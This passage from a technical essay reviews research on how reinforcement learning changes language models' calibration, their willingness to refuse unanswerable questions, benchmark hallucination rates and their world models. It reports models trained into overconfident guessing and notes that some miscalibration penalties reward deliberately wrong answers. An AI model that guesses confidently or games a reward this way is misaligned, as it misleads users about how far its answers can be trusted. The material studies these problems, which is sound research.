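where $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $n$ is the total. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Here are three imaginary models that each get 60 of 100 questions right:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
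|---|---|---|
| 90% on every question | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 60% on every question | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% on 50 questions (45 right), 30% on the rest (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated and useless as a guide to which answers to trust. The Brier score separates it from the third.

An early sign that post-training harms calibration came from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On a multiple-choice test, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but they matched it less well after post-training, which relied on human preferences. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied RL that rewards correct answers, and they measured the confidence a model states in words.

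They trained Qwen2.5-7B by GRPO on 20,000 questions whose answers require facts from two different paragraphs. In a third of the examples they removed one of the two paragraphs, and in another third they removed both, so the model often lacked what it needed. One version earned 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another also had to state a confidence $q$, and its reward was

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

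with $c=1$ for a correct answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one. They then tested both on the same task and on six other sets of questions, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and common sense.

| | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RL, right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
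| RL, reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary RL reduced calibration error on the trained task and increased it on the others. The second row is almost exactly what a model would score if it claimed to be 100% sure of every answer, because its calibration error would then equal its share of wrong answers, which is 0.37 on the trained task and 0.46 on the others. The error therefore fell on the trained task because the model was right more often, and users could not use its stated confidence to tell which answers were right. The untrained model was little better. If it was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence was about 93%. Here RL removed what little calibration the model had and, more importantly, failed to build any.

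Training on mathematics gave the same result. Calibration error on other subjects rose from 0.45 to 0.49 with the ordinary reward and fell to 0.25 with the new one.

We can see why the new reward works from a short calculation. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-\big[\,p(1-q)^2+(1-p)\,q^2\,\big]$$

The expected reward is largest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the model's chance $p$ of being right, where the reward is $p^2$. The model therefore does best to state its confidence honestly, and because $p^2$ grows with $p$, it still does best to give its most likely answer. If it has a 70% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.49 when it states 70% and 0.40 when it states 100%. The ordinary reward averages 0.70 in both cases.

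Other penalties for miscalibration can give a model a reason to answer hard questions wrong on purpose. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the squared one, an answer with a 30% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 30% would earn 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the squared penalty avoids this problem because it is bounded.

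Part of the confidence reward's benefit comes from having the model reason about its uncertainty before it states its confidence. When the researchers prompted the ordinary RL model to do this, its calibration error on the other sets fell from 0.46 to 0.39, about the same as the untrained model's. The confidence reward had a much larger effect, since a model trained with it had an error of only 0.26 without this reasoning. Adding a short stage of SFT on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before the mathematics training gave the best calibration of all, but accuracy on the other subjects dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%. The researchers suspect the SFT caused forgetting.

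Even the best-calibrated models were far from reliable outside their training. An error of 0.21 is large, and they sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

### Refusing to answer

A model that recognises a question as unanswerable can say so instead of stating a low confidence. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how RL affects this behaviour. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, all solvable. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

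Refusals fell in all four models. In the example reported with before-and-after figures, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before RL and 8% afterwards, a drop of nearly three-quarters. The largest reported drops were more than 80%.

The decline in refusals is closer to a genetic trade-off than to the decay of an unused ability. On a solvable problem, a refusal earns nothing, while a guess earns a reward whenever it is right. Training therefore works against refusing at every step, whereas under relaxed selection there would be no pressure against it.

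As a remedy, Shi, Zhao and Song replaced some of the training problems with unanswerable versions. The language model o3-mini made these by, for example, deleting a key fact or adding an impossible condition. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 87% were unanswerable. On these problems, the model being trained received a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for anything else. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model refused after RL, first with no such problems in training and then with 10%.

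| Model | Word problems | Competition problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 73 | 1 → 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 2 → 90 | 9 → 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 → 79 | 0 → 75 | 1 → 70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 0 → 1 | 16 → 35 |

The cost was moderate. Averaged over five sets of solvable mathematics problems, accuracy was 2 to 4 points lower than with ordinary RL.

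This is a fairly direct test of whether a little variety can maintain a trait, which the experiments on yeast and mites didn't test because they never made one habitat rare. The answer depends on the amount of variety. Suppose a model can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones. If a share $u$ of the problems is unanswerable and the model solves the others with probability $p$, then refusing everything earns an average reward of $u$ and answering everything earns $(1-u)\,p$. Refusing everything earns a higher average reward only if $p$ is below $u/(1-u)$. The table lists this threshold alongside the average refusal rates that Shi, Zhao and Song report.

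| Unanswerable share of training | Blind refusal pays if $p$ is below | Refusals, Qwen2.5-7B | Refusals, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | under 20% | about 15% |
| 10% | 11% | about 80% | about 15% |
| 30% | 43% | about 95% | about 90% |
| 50% | 100% | about 95% | about 95% |

Making 1% of the training problems unanswerable had almost no effect on any of the models. At 10%, the 7B model refused most unanswerable problems and still solved nearly as many of the others, so it must have learned to distinguish them. The small mathematics model needed 30%. One likely reason is that when a model almost never refuses, there are almost no refusals for the reward to reinforce. At 50%, a model that can't tell the two kinds of problem apart does as well by refusing everything as by any other strategy. Accuracy on solvable problems fell at this share, with the 7B model's average dropping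 to about 45%, from about 55% when training included no unanswerable problems.

This result supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. First, the 10% strengthened a trait that was weak from the start, rather than only maintaining it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the word problems before any RL and 85% afterwards. Second, the results on factual questions are hard to interpret because all the answerable questions in the tests were mathematics. A model that had learned to refuse everything outside mathematics would also have scored 99% on unanswerable factual questions. The claim that these models recognise the limits of their knowledge is therefore well supported only for mathematics.

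The reward for refusing the added problems also matters. In Damani and colleagues' main experiment, two-thirds of the examples lacked at least one necessary paragraph, so the training data varied in this same way. With a right-or-wrong reward, the model still ended up certain of nearly everything, so varied questions do not protect a trait that isn't scored.

### How often leading models guess

The firm Artificial Analysis tests commercial models for a similar fault with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. The current version has 3,000 questions with open answers, according to the methodology published by Artificial Analysis, and each model gets one attempt at each. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

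$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{partial answers}+\text{refusals}}$$

In other words, it is the share of questions the model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of holding back. Leading models differ enormously:

| Model and effort setting | Rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
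| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |

The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the 11% for Carbon appears in *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

A model can have a high rate even when most of its answers are right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It did not answer 21% correctly, so its rate would be roughly 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. A model with half the accuracy and a rate of 20% would give about as many wrong answers. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. The third-lowest rate on the test, 8%, belongs to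 LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model than any in the table.

The rate doesn't measure calibration either. A model could accurately estimate its chance of being right on every question and still answer all of them, which is the best policy if there is no penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, as in the net score, the same model should answer only when its chance is above 50%. Two equally calibrated models could therefore be at opposite ends of the table because they use different thresholds for answering.

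The spread does show that a capable model need not guess often. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that in October Carbon ranked first on both AA-Omniscience and the overall index, with a rate of 11%. Developers can also change the rate quickly. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that it fell by 38 points between Gemini 3 Pro and its successor. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that on an earlier version of the test it fell from 92% for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. GPT-6.2 Astra's later rate of 59% may not mean that OpenAI's models have got worse again, because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced part of the question set in between.

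The companies have not published their rewards, and these figures are not enough to infer them. OpenAI may reward only correct answers and Google may penalise wrong ones, and both guesses would fit the controlled experiments. But a developer could get the same difference from SFT on examples of refusals, from a larger share of unanswerable questions, or from the instructions that accompany each prompt. A difference in reward design between companies also cannot explain why Carbon's rate rises from 4% to 11% when the user switches it from medium to high effort.

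## When reward forces an agent to model its world

Rewarding a model only for right answers doesn't force it to learn how likely it is to be right. It may not force the model to learn how its environment works either, if the model can succeed without knowing. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent needs to know how its environment works once its goals are varied and long enough. If it does well at enough multi-step goals, an observer can work out how the environment behaves from the agent's choices alone.

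### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states. Each action leads from the current state to the next one with fixed probabilities, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. A world model here is an estimate of those probabilities. A goal is a series of sub-goals that the agent must reach in order, such as entering the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher. A goal can also be a choice between several such series. The goal's depth, $n$, is the number of sub-goals in the longest series.

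For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest achievable chance. With $\delta=0.5$, for example, it must succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent.

Suppose a push opens a sticky door 30% of the time, and an observer wants to work out this figure by watching the agent. The observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press the left button and then get the door to open at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or press the right button and then get the door to open more than $k$ times. The agent does best to choose the likelier option, and its first button press shows which one it chose.

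| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings (left) | Chance of more than $k$ openings (right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

A perfect agent switches from right to left at $k=3$, and dividing 3 by the ten pushes gives 0.30, the correct figure. An agent with $\delta=0.5$ may choose the less likely option if it is at least half as likely as the other, so it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate would be between 0.2 and 0.4. The observer recovers the whole model by repeating this for every action and every pair of states.

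For a transition with probability $P$ and an estimate $\hat P$, Richens and colleagues proved that

$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each push uses two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the result. The button adds one more to the total, so ten pushes need a depth of 21. The table gives the largest possible error for the door at two depths.

| $\delta$ | Depth 21 (10 pushes) | Depth 2,001 (1,000 pushes) |
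|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.046 |

Depth matters more than skill here. At a depth of 2,001, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must have a fairly accurate estimate of how often the door opens. Rare events are an exception. If the door opened once in 1,000 pushes, the error bound at this depth with $\delta=0.5$ would be 0.0014. That is more than the door's 0.001 chance of opening, so the agent could treat the door as permanently shut.

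Few real tasks resemble the goals in the proof, such as opening a door at most three times in ten. The proof needs only a small family of these goals. Richens and colleagues think other sets of simple tasks would also work, but they haven't shown that ordinary training tasks are among them. They tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but for the agents with the most experience, the average error still fell from 0.066 at a depth of 10 to 0.031 at 600. These agents had learned an explicit world model and planned with it, so the experiment tests the recovery procedure and not whether training makes an agent build a model.

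The original theorem also covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation, which language models usually don't. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random and to environments they only partly see. For random choice, $\delta$ must be below 0.5, because an agent that chose between the door's buttons by coin toss would do at least half as well as the best agent at every value of $k$ and would reveal nothing.

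### When a world model is unnecessary

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals one step away without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to lead straight to the target. If one lever opens a gate 30% of the time and another 20%, the agent pulls the first, and it would do the same if the probabilities were 90% and 80%.

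A single long goal doesn't require much more. For one fixed maze, a memorised list of turns is enough. In the door example, the agent's choice at one value of $k$ shows only whether the probability is above or below some threshold, so the observer needs its choices at many values to find the probability. An accurate world model therefore becomes necessary only when the agent must achieve a wide range of goals, each with several steps, rather than a narrow objective.

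An agent needs even more knowledge to cope with a changed environment than to pursue new goals in the same one. Suppose a warning light in a workshop comes on whenever a machine overheats. An agent can plan well there without knowing whether the heat causes the light or the light causes the heat, but it needs to know once somebody replaces the bulb with one that is always on. Richens and colleagues reach this conclusion by combining their theorem with an earlier result about agents that adapt to new environments. It is a reason to vary the training environments as well as the tasks.

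The theorem concerns what an agent's behaviour implies about its knowledge, and it does not predict what training will remove. A language model comes out of pretraining with knowledge of many things that a narrow reward doesn't require, and that knowledge may survive RL on one task. The theorem does imply that if an agent's knowledge of the door became worse than the bound allows, the agent would fail at some of the goals in the proof, although perhaps not at any goal that its developer tests.

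### Facts that a reward makes useless

Researchers who build planning agents sometimes leave out parts of the world on purpose. Grimm and colleagues gave this practice a formal basis in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A planning agent estimates the value of a state $s$ from the reward it expects there and the value of the states that may follow:

$$v_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\,|\,s)\Big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\,|\,s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

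Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ the immediate reward, $p$ the world model's transition probabilities, and $\gamma$ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two world models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value estimates $v$ if this calculation gives the same result with both models.

For example, a delivery robot might earn 10 points for reaching any loading bay. A lift takes it to the red floor 70% of the time and to the blue floor otherwise, and both floors have a bay beside the lift. With $\gamma=0.9$, taking the lift is worth 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10) = 9. A wrong model that gives the red floor only a 10% chance gives the same value, so with this reward the robot doesn't need to learn the lift's true odds.

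The odds matter once the robot has to collect a parcel from the blue floor. The lift is worth 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.7, but under the wrong model it is worth 8.1. A robot using that model would wrongly choose the lift over a staircase worth 5. As the set of policies and values grows, fewer wrong models pass the test, so how much an agent has to know again depends on how broad the set is.

Ignoring the lift's odds is an advantage for a system with limited capacity. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, criticises older methods for modelling aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task. But the principle describes what a planner can safely leave out, and a network that has already learned the odds won't necessarily forget them.

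### Blind agents that built maps

A narrow reward can still require a detailed world model if the surroundings vary. Wijmans and colleagues showed this in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) by using RL to train agents to reach a given point in simulated houses. The agents could sense only their own movement. Their networks had a memory but no component designed for making maps, and the task did not include producing a map.

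The agents nevertheless reached the target about 95% of the time in unfamiliar houses. They followed walls, detected collisions and took shortcuts, using memories that went back about 1,000 steps. The researchers found maps of the surroundings in these memories. The maps were selective and depended on the task, as we would expect if the agents kept mainly what affected their chances of reaching the target.

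A blind agent in a new house can't know where the walls are until it hits them, so it gains from remembering where it has been. The objective was as narrow as in the maze, and the difference came from the houses. The agents started with no knowledge, so this experiment shows that reward can build a world model but doesn't test whether reward would preserve an existing one.

### Does learning to predict help language models act?

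If success depends on a world model, improving that model should also improve what an agent learns from reward. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, using small language models trained from scratch to solve Rubik's Cubes. Each model receives the scrambled cube only once, before it outputs a sequence of moves, so it has to keep track of the colours itself.

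Some models learned only to imitate the best moves. Others first learned to predict the colours of the squares after random moves, or learned both tasks together. Gupta and colleagues then trained all of them with GRPO, rewarding them for solving the cube. The table gives the percentage of standard cubes solved.

| First stage of training | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7 | 16.9 |
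| Colours, then moves | 23.5 | 27.9 |
| Colours and moves together | 25.7 | 29.6 |

The models that had learned to predict colours started higher and gained about twice as much from GRPO. They also used this knowledge to choose moves. When the researchers replaced a model's internal record of the cube with that of a different cube, these models were more likely to choose a move that suited the substitute.

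The link between the quality of the world model and the gain from GRPO is less certain. Gupta and colleagues trained 41 models per cube size with different amounts of colour prediction, and measured how accurately they could read the colours from each network's activity. On the smaller 2×2×2 cube, the correlation between this accuracy and the gain was 0.80. On the standard cube it was only 0.35, but rose to 0.84 after they removed the models with the weakest world models. One reason to remove them is that a model that starts near zero has more room to improve. But on the standard cube, a model trained without colour prediction gained 6.4 points, while the model trained with the most colour prediction gained 6.1.

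*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) applied the idea to pretrained language models. Given what has happened so far and a possible action, the agent predicts what it will observe next. It earns a reward if a separate model judges the prediction close enough in meaning to the real observation. We can call this method prediction RL, to distinguish it from task RL, which rewards success.

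| Percentage of successes | Household tasks | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| SFT on the same predictions | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Prediction RL | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Task RL | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Prediction RL, then task RL | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Prediction RL alone more than doubled success on household tasks, although the agent was never rewarded for completing one. People who didn't know which model had made a prediction accepted 11% of its predictions on these tasks before this training and 67% after it. The models that had both kinds of RL did best, but they also had the most training.

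As a control, the researchers trained a model on the same data but rewarded it for using the right format. It reached only 15.1% on household tasks, and they concluded that the gains came from knowledge of the environment. Che and colleagues used stricter controls in the same environment. They rewarded one model for matching the true next observation, another for matching an observation from a different moment, and a third by coin toss.

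| Basis of the reward | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Wrong observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin toss | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The coin toss produced nearly three-quarters of the improvement in single attempts. Training on wrong observations made the model's predictions much worse, but the model still completed almost as many tasks as the one trained on true observations. All three trained models repeated themselves less and wrote fewer invalid commands. When Che and colleagues removed the list of valid actions, the model trained on true observations did worse than the other two.

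The two controls may disagree because GRPO doesn't update the model when all the rewards in a group are equal. The format reward therefore stops changing the model once every answer has the right format. The coin-toss reward keeps changing it, because eight tosses almost never all match. This means the format control doesn't rule out effects of the training process itself. It is still unclear why random changes would help.

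Correct predictions may matter more when the agent can't see the state, as with the Rubik's Cube, or can't undo a mistake, as in Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner stays there. An agent in the household environment can look at the result of each action and try again. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025), a small model trained by RL on Sokoban solved 25.6% of puzzles when its reasoning contained a plan, 28.9% when it contained a prediction of the next state, and 36.3% when it contained both.

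### World models before and after RL

These experiments mostly measure how much a world model helps RL, and very few measure how RL for task success changes a world model, which is the effect that matters for narrowing.

*How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) provides the most direct measurement. It reports a model's average error per token in predicting the true next state of its environment, on held-out examples. Task RL applied to the original model increased this error, while prediction RL reduced it. Most of that improvement remained when task RL followed prediction RL.

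This is evidence that a reward for success can damage a world model, but a higher error per token does not establish that an agent would now expect the wrong thing to happen. The models had to predict without reasoning first, and task RL may have changed how they word an observation or how confident they are, as chat training does with ordinary text. The comparison also covered only the environment the agent was trained in, where knowledge of the surroundings should be most useful. Nobody appears to have tested parts of the world that the task never involves, where we would expect the reward to do less to preserve the model's knowledge.

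*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) also compares a model before and after RL, but the reward there was for prediction. At steps where the model, working at a computer terminal, wrote down what it expected to happen, it was right 69.9% of the time before RL on predicting environments and 78.3% after. This shows that RL can improve a world model when the reward depends on one, but leaves open what happens under other rewards.

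Developers can also add the missing pressure directly. *ECHO* (2026) trains an agent by GRPO on its actions and, in the same update, trains it to predict the terminal's output:

$$\text{total loss}=\text{GRPO loss}+\lambda\times\text{prediction error}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight given to prediction in training. Prediction adds little computation because the agent has already produced the actions and received the output. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) describes a similar method that trains on selected observations, favouring those that follow less predictable actions. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) instead uses prediction as a warm-up, and includes the results of mistakes, such as the error message after an invalid date.

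ECHO's added loss protects only knowledge of what the agent encounters in its own attempts, and those attempts may become less varied as training goes on.
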